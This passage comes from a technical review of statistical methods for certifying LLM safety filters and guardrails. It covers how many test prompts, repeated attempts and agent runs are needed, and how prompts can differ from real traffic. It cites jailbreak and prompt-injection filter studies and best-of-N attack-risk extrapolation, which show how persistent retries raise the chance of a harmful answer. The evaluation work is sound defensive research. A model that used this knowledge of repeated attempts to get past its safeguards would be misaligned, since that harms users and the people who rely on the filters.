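A developer can also calculate the threshold from harmful requests alone. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an existing algorithm that sets a threshold from an order statistic of one class's scores. For a filter, this limits the share of harmful requests that get through, rather than the harm rate across all requests. Limiting that share to 1% takes 299 harmful requests and a threshold that blocks all of them.

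Some methods give a weaker guarantee that holds only on average. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which studies when a language model should withhold an answer, uses one such method, conformal risk control. In its example, with 300 calibration problems and a target of 6.5%, the rule lets at most 18 wrong answers through, which keeps the expected error rate at or below 19/301, or 6.3%. *Conf-Guard* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for detecting jailbreaks that span several turns of a conversation.

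If the developer sets the filter threshold from $N$ prompts, the harm rate is at most $1/(N+1)$ on average, so 99 prompts would be enough for an average of at most 1%. But the developer uses only one sample, and with a sample of 99 prompts there may be a 37% chance that the harm rate exceeds 1%.

### Testing the settings in order

Filter settings don't always lie on one scale. The 20 settings might be 20 different instructions to a language model that screens requests. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice as a series of hypothesis tests, one for each setting. Each test starts from the hypothesis that the setting's harm rate is above the limit. The developer calculates a p-value, which bounds the chance of getting as few harmful answers as the test found if that hypothesis were true, and certifies the setting if the p-value is low enough. With $N$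 prompts and no harmful answers, the p-value is $0.99^N$.

Twenty tests create up to 20 chances of certifying a bad setting. The Bonferroni correction divides the error probability equally among the tests, so each p-value has to be at most $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. A setting then needs 597 clean prompts, the same number as in Luedtke and Ahmed's bound, because both use the union bound. As before, the same judged answers can be used for all 20 settings.

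The developer can instead test the settings in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stop at the first one that fails. Each test can then use the full error probability of 0.05, so 299 clean prompts are enough. To certify any bad setting, the developer must certify the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most 0.05.

In return, the developer has to choose the order without looking at the test results, and gives up every setting after the first failure. If the first setting has a harm rate of 0.3%, it has only a 41% chance of answering all 299 prompts without harm. If it fails, the developer certifies nothing, even if the second setting had no harmful answers. Stopping at the first failure loses nothing when each setting lets through everything that the stricter ones do, since any harmful answer then counts against all later settings too. The loss can be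 serious for 20 differently worded instructions, which have no natural order.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two ways to reduce this loss. The developer can learn a good order from separate data, or start at several points in the order and divide the error probability among them. With four starting points, each test needs 437 clean prompts. Whichever method the developer uses, the guarantee covers all certified settings at once, so the developer can use the same prompts to pick the setting that looks most helpful, without a further correction.

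Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested 200 confidence thresholds in a fixed order to decide when a language model should withhold an answer. Testing began with the strictest threshold and stopped at the first failure. The tasks included answering factual questions and extracting names from text. For error limits of 20% or less, this procedure certified between 51 and 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, depending on the statistical test.

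The low number was mainly because the models made too many mistakes. If a model's error rate is $\mu$ and the limit is $p_{\max}$, any valid method has to withhold at least a share $(\mu-p_{\max})/(1-p_{\max})$ of the answers. For a small model that had a 42% error rate on one task, a limit of 10% would mean withholding at least 36% of its answers.

Starting the search at the strictest threshold may have contributed, because that threshold leaves the fewest answers to test. The simplest of Kotte's three tests cannot certify a 10% limit with fewer than 150 answers, even if all are correct, so the search can end at its first step. A filter with a limit on harm per request doesn't have this problem, because every setting is tested on all the prompts.

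### Certified safety filters

The closest published example to the 20-setting filter is a study of system prompts for a model that blocks or allows requests. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) generated 20 candidate prompts from training data. They used Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction, at an error probability of 0.10, to find the prompts that missed at most a set share of attacks (10%, 20% or 30%). From those, they selected the one that allowed the most harmless inputs.

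For attacks hidden in documents, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a 10% limit on missed attacks, the selected prompt missed 6% of attacks in a separate test and allowed 84% of harmless documents. A prompt from an ordinary optimizer allowed 90% of harmless documents but missed 33% of attacks. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. But in 4 of the 12 prompt-injection cases, none of the 20 candidates qualified. A second method, which writes new prompts in response to limited feedback from the certification data, found a qualifying prompt in all 12.

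Sample size explains part of the difficulty. One dataset had 149 attacks for certification. To qualify for the 10% limit, a candidate could miss at most five of them, or 3.4%. With the 903 attacks in another dataset, it could miss about 7%. A limit of 1% would take 528 attacks with none missed, and two of the study's four datasets did not have that many.

The guarantee on helpfulness is much weaker. Even with 897 harmless documents and an error probability of 0.05, the paper's formula only guarantees that the selected prompt is within about 12 percentage points of the most helpful certified one. Jawad and colleagues also note that the certificate doesn't cover changes in the mix of attacks or attackers who adapt to the filter.

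In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) certify settings for a method that checks each claim while a model is writing and rewrites the ones a guardrail model flags. All the settings they evaluated stayed below a limit of 10% on two sets of harmful requests. But the same guardrail model also scores the finished answers, so the certificate limits only the risk that this model detects.

### Certifying answers to one prompt

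*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies a chance constraint to hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. A model that answers with some randomness may be right on one attempt at a question and wrong on the next, and the constraint limits how often it is wrong on each question.

The procedure generates answers one by one, and an automatic checker marks each as valid or invalid. After $n$ answers, it calculates the invalid share and a margin of error,

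$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2\log_2(2n)/\alpha\big)}{2n}}.$$

The margin is wider than it would be for a single test because the procedure checks the result after every answer. If the invalid share plus the margin is at most the limit, the question passes and the user receives the next answer the model generates. If the share minus the margin is above the limit, the question fails and the user gets no answer. The user also gets no answer if neither happens within a set number of attempts.

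Mohandas tested this with Llama 3.3 70B on short factual questions. The limit was 40% invalid answers, the error probability was 0.05, and the maximum was 40 attempts.

| Questions | Passed | Failed | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 9.3 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 14.7 |
| Hard | 0% | 100% | 6.1 |

Nobody could answer some of the hard questions, such as those about future events. The checker found no invalid answers among those that users would have received. Two common methods, one based on the model's confidence and the other on agreement between its answers, accepted nearly all questions and returned many invalid answers to the hard ones.

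The reported averages of 9.3 and 6.1 answers are impossible under the published formula. With a limit of 40%, a question needs at least 17 answers to pass, even if all are valid, and at least 7 to fail. Either the experiments used a different formula or the paper contains an error. Mohandas also doesn't report the number of questions, which makes the percentages hard to interpret.

Even if the procedure works as described, its guarantee covers only the question tested, not the filter's overall harm rate, so each new question needs its own series of answers. A limit as low as 1% requires about 32,300 valid answers to the same question, with no invalid ones, before the user receives a reply. If the developer fixed the number of attempts in advance, 299 valid answers would be enough.

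## Prompts from shared templates and repeated attempts

Test prompts are often related. A developer may write 200 requests by hand and generate ten variants of each, or run every prompt several times. A model that handles one variant badly is more likely to handle the others badly too, so ten variants provide less information than ten unrelated prompts. In the filter example, with ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the developer needs 4,270 prompts instead of 2,247.

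### The design effect

Suppose $N$ prompts come from $b$ templates, with $m$ prompts from each. As before, $Y$ is the extra loss from a bad setting compared with the best one, and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the values of $Y$ for two prompts from the same template, and assume different templates are independent.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. The $N$ prompts contribute $N$ variances of $\sigma^2$. Each prompt also shares its template with $m-1$ others, which adds $N(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing the total by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average:

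$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y_N) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term from survey statistics that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Kish (1965). Dividing $N$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If templates differ in size, the average size is a reasonable substitute for $m$.

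With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 1.9. Because the templates are independent, the developer can treat each template's average as a single draw. The variance of that average is at most $0.05 \times 1.9/10 = 0.0095$, so the earlier formula gives 427 templates, or 4,270 prompts. The formula's constant of 3 is less conservative here, because the averages can be very skewed if two settings disagree on every prompt from a few templates. Bennett's inequality, a standard result that uses both the range and the variance, gives 450 templates.

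Adding variants to a small set of templates soon stops helping, because the effective sample size stays below $b/\rho$ however large $m$ is. Fifty templates with a correlation of 0.1 are never worth more than 500 independent prompts, and the filter example needs at least 225 templates even with unlimited variants.

The correlation must be calculated for the quantity that matters to the decision. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,000 rows, grouped by document, that was equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median but 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. For choosing a filter setting, the relevant correlation is among the loss differences, and it may be very different from the correlation among the losses themselves.

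In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, four models answered 120 prompts five times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. This correction applies to comparisons between groups of prompts. It would make the intervals too wide in a comparison of models that all answered the same prompts, because the differences between prompts cancel.

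For a test with no failures, the effective sample size is only a rough guide. Kaur recommends modelling the differences between prompt families directly, with a beta distribution of harm rates. Suppose a model has an average harm rate of 1% and answers 300 prompts from 30 templates, again with a correlation of 0.1. It has a 12% chance of passing without a failure under the beta model, compared with 5% if all 300 prompts were independent. Using the effective sample size of 158 in the usual formula would give 20%. Keeping the chance at 5% takes 430 prompts under the beta model, compared with 299 independent prompts.

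### Two rates in one model card

Repeated answers to one prompt are also a family, and a report that doesn't separate prompts from answers can be ambiguous. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the response was more harmful than a standard refusal.

Four of the 328 prompts were flagged, a rate of 1.2% with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The exact rate per answer is unknown because the card does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 answers were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per answer applies to a user who sends such a request once, and the rate per prompt to a user who sends it five times.

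### New prompts or more answers?

Let $V_b$ be the variance between prompts, which comes from some prompts having higher harm rates than others, and $V_w$ the average variance between answers to the same prompt. With $N$ prompts and $m$ answers to each, the average has variance

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V_b + \frac{V_w}{m}\right).$$

Adding answers per prompt reduces only the second term, while adding prompts reduces both. For a fixed total of $T = Nm$ answers, the variance is $(mV_b + V_w)/T$, which is lowest with one answer per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches this conclusion for when new prompts require no extra resources.

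If they do cost something, repeats can be worthwhile. Let $c_p$ be the cost of writing a prompt and $c_a$ the cost of generating and judging one answer. A budget $B$ pays for $B/(c_p + mc_a)$ prompts, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(V_b + \frac{V_w}{m}\right)(c_p + mc_a).$$

After multiplying out, only $mc_aV_b$ and $c_pV_w/m$ depend on $m$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of answers per prompt is

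$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_a}\cdot\frac{V_w}{V_b}}.$$

If the two variances are equal and an expert-written prompt costs nine times as much as a judged answer, the best number of answers per prompt is three, which gives a variance 20% lower than one answer per prompt on the same budget. A developer who draws prompts from a log of past requests pays almost nothing for each new prompt and should normally run each one once.

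Differences between items are often the largest source of variance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 72% of the variance on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, to differences between questions in the same category. Using calls to test more questions and wordings, instead of asking each question three times, roughly halved the error.

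However, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) identifies a component of a judge model's noise that falls with the square of the number of repeats, so a second call on the same item can reduce the error more than a new item would.

Repeated runs also help if the target is a fixed list of tasks instead of the population they were drawn from. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget of 1,100 runs. One run per task gives the exact score if all five runs of every task agree, but the evaluator can't know whether they do. They therefore run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time, and use the number of disagreements between the two runs to bound the error. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations,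 with a median reduction of 30.6%.

Those intervals apply only to the 4,400 planned runs. A developer concerned with future prompts can measure precision without running each prompt twice, because the spread among single answers to independent prompts already includes both the variance between prompts and the variance between repeated answers to the same prompt.

### Agent episodes

An agent's behaviour can vary a lot between runs of the same task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Their standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random.

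If an agent solves half of the 500 tasks, a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points accounts for about 45% of the sampling variance of a single-run score, so the correlation between runs of the same task is about 0.55. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting this correlation because it separates task difficulty from the agent's inconsistency.

Suppose a developer has \$100,000 for a safety test, a new task costs \$2,000 to build, and each run costs \$500, including expert review. With a correlation of 0.5, the best number of runs per task is two:

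| Runs per task | Tasks | Episodes | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 33 | 66 | 44 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 40 |
| 10 | 14 | 140 | 25 |

Running each task one, two or four times makes little difference, but the design with the most episodes is the worst. If the tasks already existed, the same money would pay for one run of each of 200 different tasks.

None of these samples can rule out rare harm. Forty independent episodes without a failure give an upper bound of about 7% on the harm rate. If runs of the same task always had the same outcome, 100 clean episodes from 25 tasks would give a weaker bound of 11%, despite the larger number of episodes.

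Some published recommendations call for more repeats because they address a different question. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates how many runs an agent configuration needs on a given task for its average score to have a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in such averages reflects real differences. The number is $4(1-\rho)/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the reliability of a single run, which gives 4 runs for a reliability of 0.5 and 16 for 0.2. These numbers suit comparisons of configurations on known tasks, but the precision of an estimated harm rate across all tasks depends mainly on how many tasks the developer tests.

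### When users can try again

A user who gets a refusal can send the same request again. If one harmful answer is enough to do damage, the loss should be 1 whenever at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Let $p$ be the harm rate of a randomly drawn prompt. If attempts on the same prompt are independent, the risk over $k$ attempts is

$$R_k = \mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big].$$

This depends on how the harm is spread across prompts as well as on the average rate. Compare a model that gives a harmful answer to every prompt 1% of the time with one that does so 2% of the time on half the prompts and never on the rest:

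| Attempts | All prompts at 1% | Half at 2%, half at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The developer can't distinguish the two models with one answer per prompt. Two answers per prompt are hardly better, because among 2,500 prompts the expected number with two harmful answers is 0.25 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. If the developer spends the same 5,000 answers on 50 prompts with 100 attempts each, about 32 prompts produce at least one harmful answer from the first model and about 22 from the second, which is usually enough to distinguish them. The best way to divide the budget here is therefore to use few prompts with many attempts each, which is almost the reverse of the best division for estimating an average rate.

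The developer can set an upper limit on the risk without knowing the spread. For a given average failure rate $\bar p$, the risk over $k$ attempts is highest when all prompts have the same rate, so it is at most $1-(1-\bar p)^k$. To show with 95% confidence that the risk over 100 attempts is at most 1%, the developer can run about 29,800 different prompts once each without a failure, or 299 prompts 100 times each (29,900 answers) without a failure. The second test needs far fewer prompts, and it remains valid if attempts on the same prompt influence one another, provided that the test attempts follow the same process as real ones.

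The SAA guarantee for the filter also holds if each scenario is a prompt together with its 100 attempts. A filter that screens only the request treats identical retries the same way, so two settings still differ on at most 5% of scenarios, and 2,247 prompts are still enough. Running every attempt could take 224,700 answers, but fewer are needed if each stricter setting refuses everything a laxer one refuses. In that case, only prompts that some settings allow and others refuse can affect the choice. At most about 5% of prompts are in that group, so roughly 11,000 answers are enough.

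### How often verdicts change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one verdict (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority verdict of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but 90.3% at temperature 1.

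Some of this variation came from the judge model. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, but the judge's verdicts on those answers were still mixed for nine of the prompts.

Judging a prompt by its majority result is a poor standard if users can retry. A prompt that produces harm in 2 of 20 runs counts as safe, yet at a rate of 10% per attempt, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one harmful answer. The study also estimates how many attempts a persistent user would need. Among the 454 combinations of model and prompt that produced at least one fully compliant answer, the median expected number was two. With 20 runs per prompt, however, the lowest nonzero rate that can appear is 1 in 20, so prompts that produce harm once in a thousand attempts are mostly missing from this figure. It describes the prompts that produce harm most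 often and can't be extrapolated to the rest.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran four models on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. At temperature 0, each model answered every prompt 3 times in a shallow test and 100 times in a deeper one. The share of prompts with no failures was lower in the deeper test for every model. This is what more attempts would produce even if the shallow test had estimated the failure rate perfectly, so the rates themselves are more informative. They depend heavily on what counts as a failure:

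| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also other answers that should have been refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater multiplies these rates by the number of requests to predict incidents, for instance 5,361 harmful answers from Gemma per 100,000 requests. The paper presents this as an approximation that assumes independent answers, but the expected number only requires that the requests be like the ones in the test. Independence affects the precision of the estimate. Each model gave 9,000 answers, but if answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, they would give only as much precision as about 180 independent answers. The margin on Gemma's 5.4% would then be about 3.3 points instead of 0.5. At temperature 0 the correlation may well be higher.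 When comparing temperatures, Broadwater resamples whole prompts, which accounts for the correlation.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

Running every prompt 1,000 times is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolate from shorter tests. Their method, SABER, assumes that success rates across prompts follow a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, and that attempts on the same prompt are independent. For large $k$, the share of prompts that survive all $k$ attempts is then proportional to $k^{-a}$. After measuring the risk over $n$ attempts, the researchers predict

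$$1-R_k \approx (1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{a}.$$

A small $a$ means that many prompts have rates close to zero, so the risk grows slowly.

The prediction method was tested on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. Using 100 attempts per request, it predicted the risk over 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. The simpler method underestimates the risk because it assigns a rate of zero to any request with no successes in 100 attempts. A request with a true rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of producing harm within 1,000.

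SABER's prediction was also too low in 9 of the 12 combinations, by 6 points in the worst case. Reducing the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and reducing it to 40 raised the error to 2.9.

The extrapolation depends on the shape of the distribution near zero, where 100 attempts provide little information. For the model with a 2% failure rate on half the prompts and zero on the rest, a beta distribution with the same average and variance gives a risk of 50% over 100 attempts, fairly close to the true 43%. Over 1,000 attempts it gives 91%, but the true risk is 50%, because half the prompts never fail. The prediction can also be too low if a few prompts fail often and the others all have the same small failure rate that 100 attempts seldom reveal. Feng and colleagues also caution that the fitted parameters are specific to one set of requests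 and one combination of attack, model and judge.

### A lower bound for each prompt

Attempts on the same prompt may not be independent, for example when a model can see its earlier answers. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) allow any dependence between attempts on a prompt, as long as the prompts are i.i.d. For each new prompt, their method gives a lower bound $L$ on the number of the attempt that produces the first unsafe answer. The bound is meant to hold for 90% of prompts.

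The researchers first train a model to predict how soon a prompt will produce an unsafe answer. They then run separate calibration prompts and make the predictions more cautious until at most about 10% of prompts fail earlier than predicted. Testing every prompt for long enough would exceed the budget, so they choose at random, before collecting any answers, which prompts get all the attempts needed to check their predictions and which get none. In the calibration, they give more weight to prompts that were less likely to be chosen, which corrects for the ones left out.

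In the experiment, Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million completions of 99,442 sentence beginnings, and a classifier labelled the completions as toxic or not. The bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget. A simpler random allocation gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the experimental result. Even if every calibration prompt gets all its attempts, the guaranteed share at 95% confidence is about 3 percentage points below the target with 20,000 calibration prompts and 26 points below with 300. The guarantee is also an average over all prompts, so Davidov and colleagues warn that a developer can't pick the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold. A user who looks for the prompts most likely to fail is making the same kind of selection.

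## Test prompts that differ from real use

The guarantees so far apply to the distribution that produced the test prompts. If real requests follow a different one, the developer faces two kinds of error. Sampling error comes from testing only $N$ prompts, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. Distribution error is the difference between the average loss over the test distribution and the average loss over real requests, and running more test prompts does not reduce it.

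Distribution error can be much the larger of the two. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on auditing generative AI, measured how models respond to users in crisis. Switching from a naturalistic mixture of prompts to the worst-case way of eliciting the behaviour changed the reported rate by more than 30 percentage points, while repeating the same test changed it by only a few. But for another of the four behaviours studied, the choice of prompts changed the rate by no more than about 6 points.

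### How far a choice can go wrong

Suppose 1% of the test prompts are attacks, but attacks make up 11% of requests after release. A lax filter setting lets through half of the attacks and wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests. A strict setting lets through 10% of the attacks and wrongly refuses 4%. With the usual weights, the expected losses are:

| Share of attacks | Lax setting | Strict setting |
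|---|---|---|
| 1% (test) | 0.0070 | 0.0089 |
| 11% (real use) | 0.0568 | 0.0181 |

The lax setting is better on the test distribution, so a larger test only makes the developer more likely to choose it. In real use, its optimality gap is 0.039, nearly twice the tolerance.

A general bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of scenarios. Let $Q$ be the test distribution and $P$ the deployment distribution, with densities $q$ and $p$. In the example the distance is 0.1, because only the share of attacks changes, from 1% to 11%. Let $Y$ again be the difference in loss between two options. If losses lie between 0 and 1, $Y$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, and

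$$\mathbb{E}_P[Y]-\mathbb{E}_Q[Y] = \int_{p>q} Y\,(p-q)\,d\xi \;-\; \int_{p<q} Y\,(q-p)\,d\xi \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Moving from the test distribution to real use adds a total probability of $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ to some scenarios and removes the same amount from others. The expected difference rises most, by $2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, if $Y$ is 1 wherever probability is added and $-1$ wherever it is removed. The optimality gap in real use is therefore at most the gap on the test distribution plus $2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$.

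A distance of 0.1 permits a shift of 0.2, ten times the tolerance of 0.02. Even a distance of 0.01 could produce a shift as large as the tolerance. The actual shift in the example is about 0.041, well below the bound, because the two settings treat most requests alike. If any two settings differ on at most 5% of real requests, the gap in real use can't exceed 0.05, whatever prompts the developer tested. The developer can check this on a log of requests, but only for the period the log covers. In the example, the two settings differ on about 3% of requests before the increase in attacks and 7% after it.

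### Two benchmarks and ordinary traffic

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity used word frequencies, and the other used sentence vectors from a neural network.

| Average similarity | Word frequencies | Sentence vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Between benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
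| Between benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to real queries. Any set of prompts on a narrow subject would show part of this gap, because people ask chatbots about many subjects. The figures also can't be converted into a total variation distance, so they can't be used to calculate how large the error could be.

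Kaur's theoretical point doesn't depend on them. A model might cause harm only on a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but very common in use. A test with no failures therefore puts no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment unless the developer assumes some link between the distribution of test requests and that of real ones.

The comparison covers only ordinary traffic. Kaur acknowledges that a benchmark of attacks may differ greatly from ordinary use but resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attack traffic. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

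One way to relate a benchmark to real use is to assume that it represents only the harmful requests. After 520 clean answers on AdvBench, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%. If AdvBench's prompts were random draws from the harmful requests that users send, and such requests made up 1% of traffic, the upper limit on harm from them would be 0.0057% of all requests. The other 99% would need a separate test.

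### Sampling by type of traffic

If the developer knows how much of the traffic belongs to each type, the test can sample each type separately and combine the results using the real shares. Suppose the model has these harm rates:

| Type of request | Share of traffic | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0.1% |
| Sensitive topic | 5% | 2% |
| Attack | 1% | 30% |

The harm rate across all traffic is 0.49%. A test with 1,000 prompts of each type would give an unweighted average of 10.7%, which does not reflect real use. Weighting the same 3,000 answers by each type's share of traffic would give an estimate of the overall rate with a standard error of 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.13 for 3,000 prompts drawn at random from traffic. Testing about 2,160 ordinary, 510 sensitive and 330 attack prompts instead would reduce the standard error to 0.075 points.

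Separate rates also let the developer update the estimate without new tests. If attacks rise to 3% of traffic, replacing ordinary requests, the harm rate becomes 1.1%. The method requires correct shares and test prompts drawn at random from real requests of each type. Five hundred attacks written by the company's own staff may not resemble users' attacks.

Social media companies have a similar problem when they estimate how often users see prohibited content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. The system samples posts with probabilities that depend on their views and a risk score, and a language model labels them. The estimate weights each post by one divided by its sampling probability, so that posts with high risk scores aren't overcounted.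 If the risk score becomes less accurate, the intervals get wider, but the estimate stays approximately unbiased. A single sample can also provide separate figures for each country or part of the site, using known totals of views. An AI developer could sample logged requests in the same way, using the filter's suspicion score as the risk score.

### Reweighting the test prompts

Importance weighting corrects a sample the developer has already drawn from the wrong distribution. Each prompt gets the weight $w(\xi) = p(\xi)/q(\xi)$, so a prompt twice as common in real use as in the test counts double. The weighted average has the right expected value because $\mathbb{E}_Q[w\,G] = \mathbb{E}_P[G]$.

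Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues report the usual measure, also due to Kish, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. The weights average 1, so their sum is about $n$. If their variance is $\chi^2$, the sum of their squares is about $n(1+\chi^2)$, and the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+\chi^2}.$$

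When attacks are 1% of the test and 11% of real requests, each attack gets a weight of 11 and every other prompt a weight of 0.90. Then $\chi^2$ is 1.01, so the effective sample size falls by about half. If attacks are 11% of the test and 1% of real requests, $\chi^2$ is only 0.10, so it is better to include too many attacks than too few.

The effective sample size is unreliable when loss and weight are related. In the example with three types of traffic, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 1,130 for the 3,000 prompts, 1,000 of each type. But their standard error is as low as that of 5,160 random requests, because the test has more prompts where harm is common. The effective sample size can also be too high when the developer is choosing a setting. If the settings differ only on attacks, which have a weight of 11, the variance limit rises from 0.05 to 0.55, and the developer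 needs about 24,700 prompts instead of 2,247.

Weighting works only if every kind of request that occurs in real use has some chance of appearing in the test, because no weight can make up for absent prompts. The developer must also know the ratio $p/q$. This is simple when requests fall into a few types with known shares, but for free text the developer has to estimate the ratio, for instance with a classifier that distinguishes test prompts from logged requests. Any mistakes in the estimate reintroduce distribution error.

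### Planning for a range of distributions

Future requests are unknown, and attackers may change theirs in response to the filter. Distributionally robust optimization deals with this uncertainty by choosing the option with the lowest worst-case expected loss over a stated neighborhood of distributions.

In the lax and strict example, the neighborhood could contain every mix with between 1% and 11% attacks. Expected loss is linear in the share of attacks, so the developer only has to check 1% and 11%. The worst-case expected loss is 0.0568 for the lax setting and 0.0181 for the strict one, so the strict setting is the robust choice. Compared with the lax setting, its expected loss is 0.002 higher if attacks stay at 1% and 0.039 lower if they reach 11%. The lax setting is better only when fewer than about 1.5% of requests are attacks.

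More general neighborhoods don't need a list of traffic types. Let $\zeta(\xi)$ be the factor by which a shifted distribution multiplies the probability of scenario $\xi$. A φ-divergence measures the size of the shift as the average of a convex penalty $\phi(\zeta)$ that is zero when $\zeta = 1$. The worst-case expected loss within a radius $\eta$ is

$$\max_{\zeta \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\zeta\, G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\zeta]=1,\;\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\phi(\zeta)] \le \eta.$$

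SAA replaces $Q$ with the sample, so the worst case is the least favourable reweighting of the tested prompts. Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*, calculates how many prompts this takes for a single option, with independent draws and losses between $-B$ and $B$. An ordinary average needs on the order of $(B/\varepsilon)^2$ prompts for a precision of $\varepsilon$, whatever the distribution. For the worst case, the number depends on how fast the penalty grows for large $\zeta$:

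| Neighborhood | Sufficient number of prompts, up to constant and logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| Total variation, Hellinger distance | No number is enough for every $Q$ |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | $(B/\varepsilon)^2\, e^{4\eta B/\varepsilon}$ |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence | $(B/\varepsilon)^2$ |
| Average over the worst share $s$ of scenarios | $B^2/(s\,\varepsilon^2)$ |

Li also proves that the last two rates are the best possible and that exponential growth is unavoidable for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Halving the tolerance squares the exponential factor in that case, but only quadruples the number of prompts with the Pearson divergence. Averaging over the worst 5% of scenarios takes about 20 times as many prompts as an ordinary average.

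The first row follows from an example with one rare harmful scenario. Suppose it has a loss of 1 and a probability of one in a million, and every other scenario has a loss of 0. A total variation distance of 0.1 allows a shifted distribution to raise that probability to about 10%, so the worst-case loss is about 0.1. A sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing the harmful scenario. When that happens, the estimate is 0, because reweighting the sample can't add a scenario it doesn't contain. For any sample size, a rare enough scenario causes the same failure. Li proves that no other estimation method avoids this.

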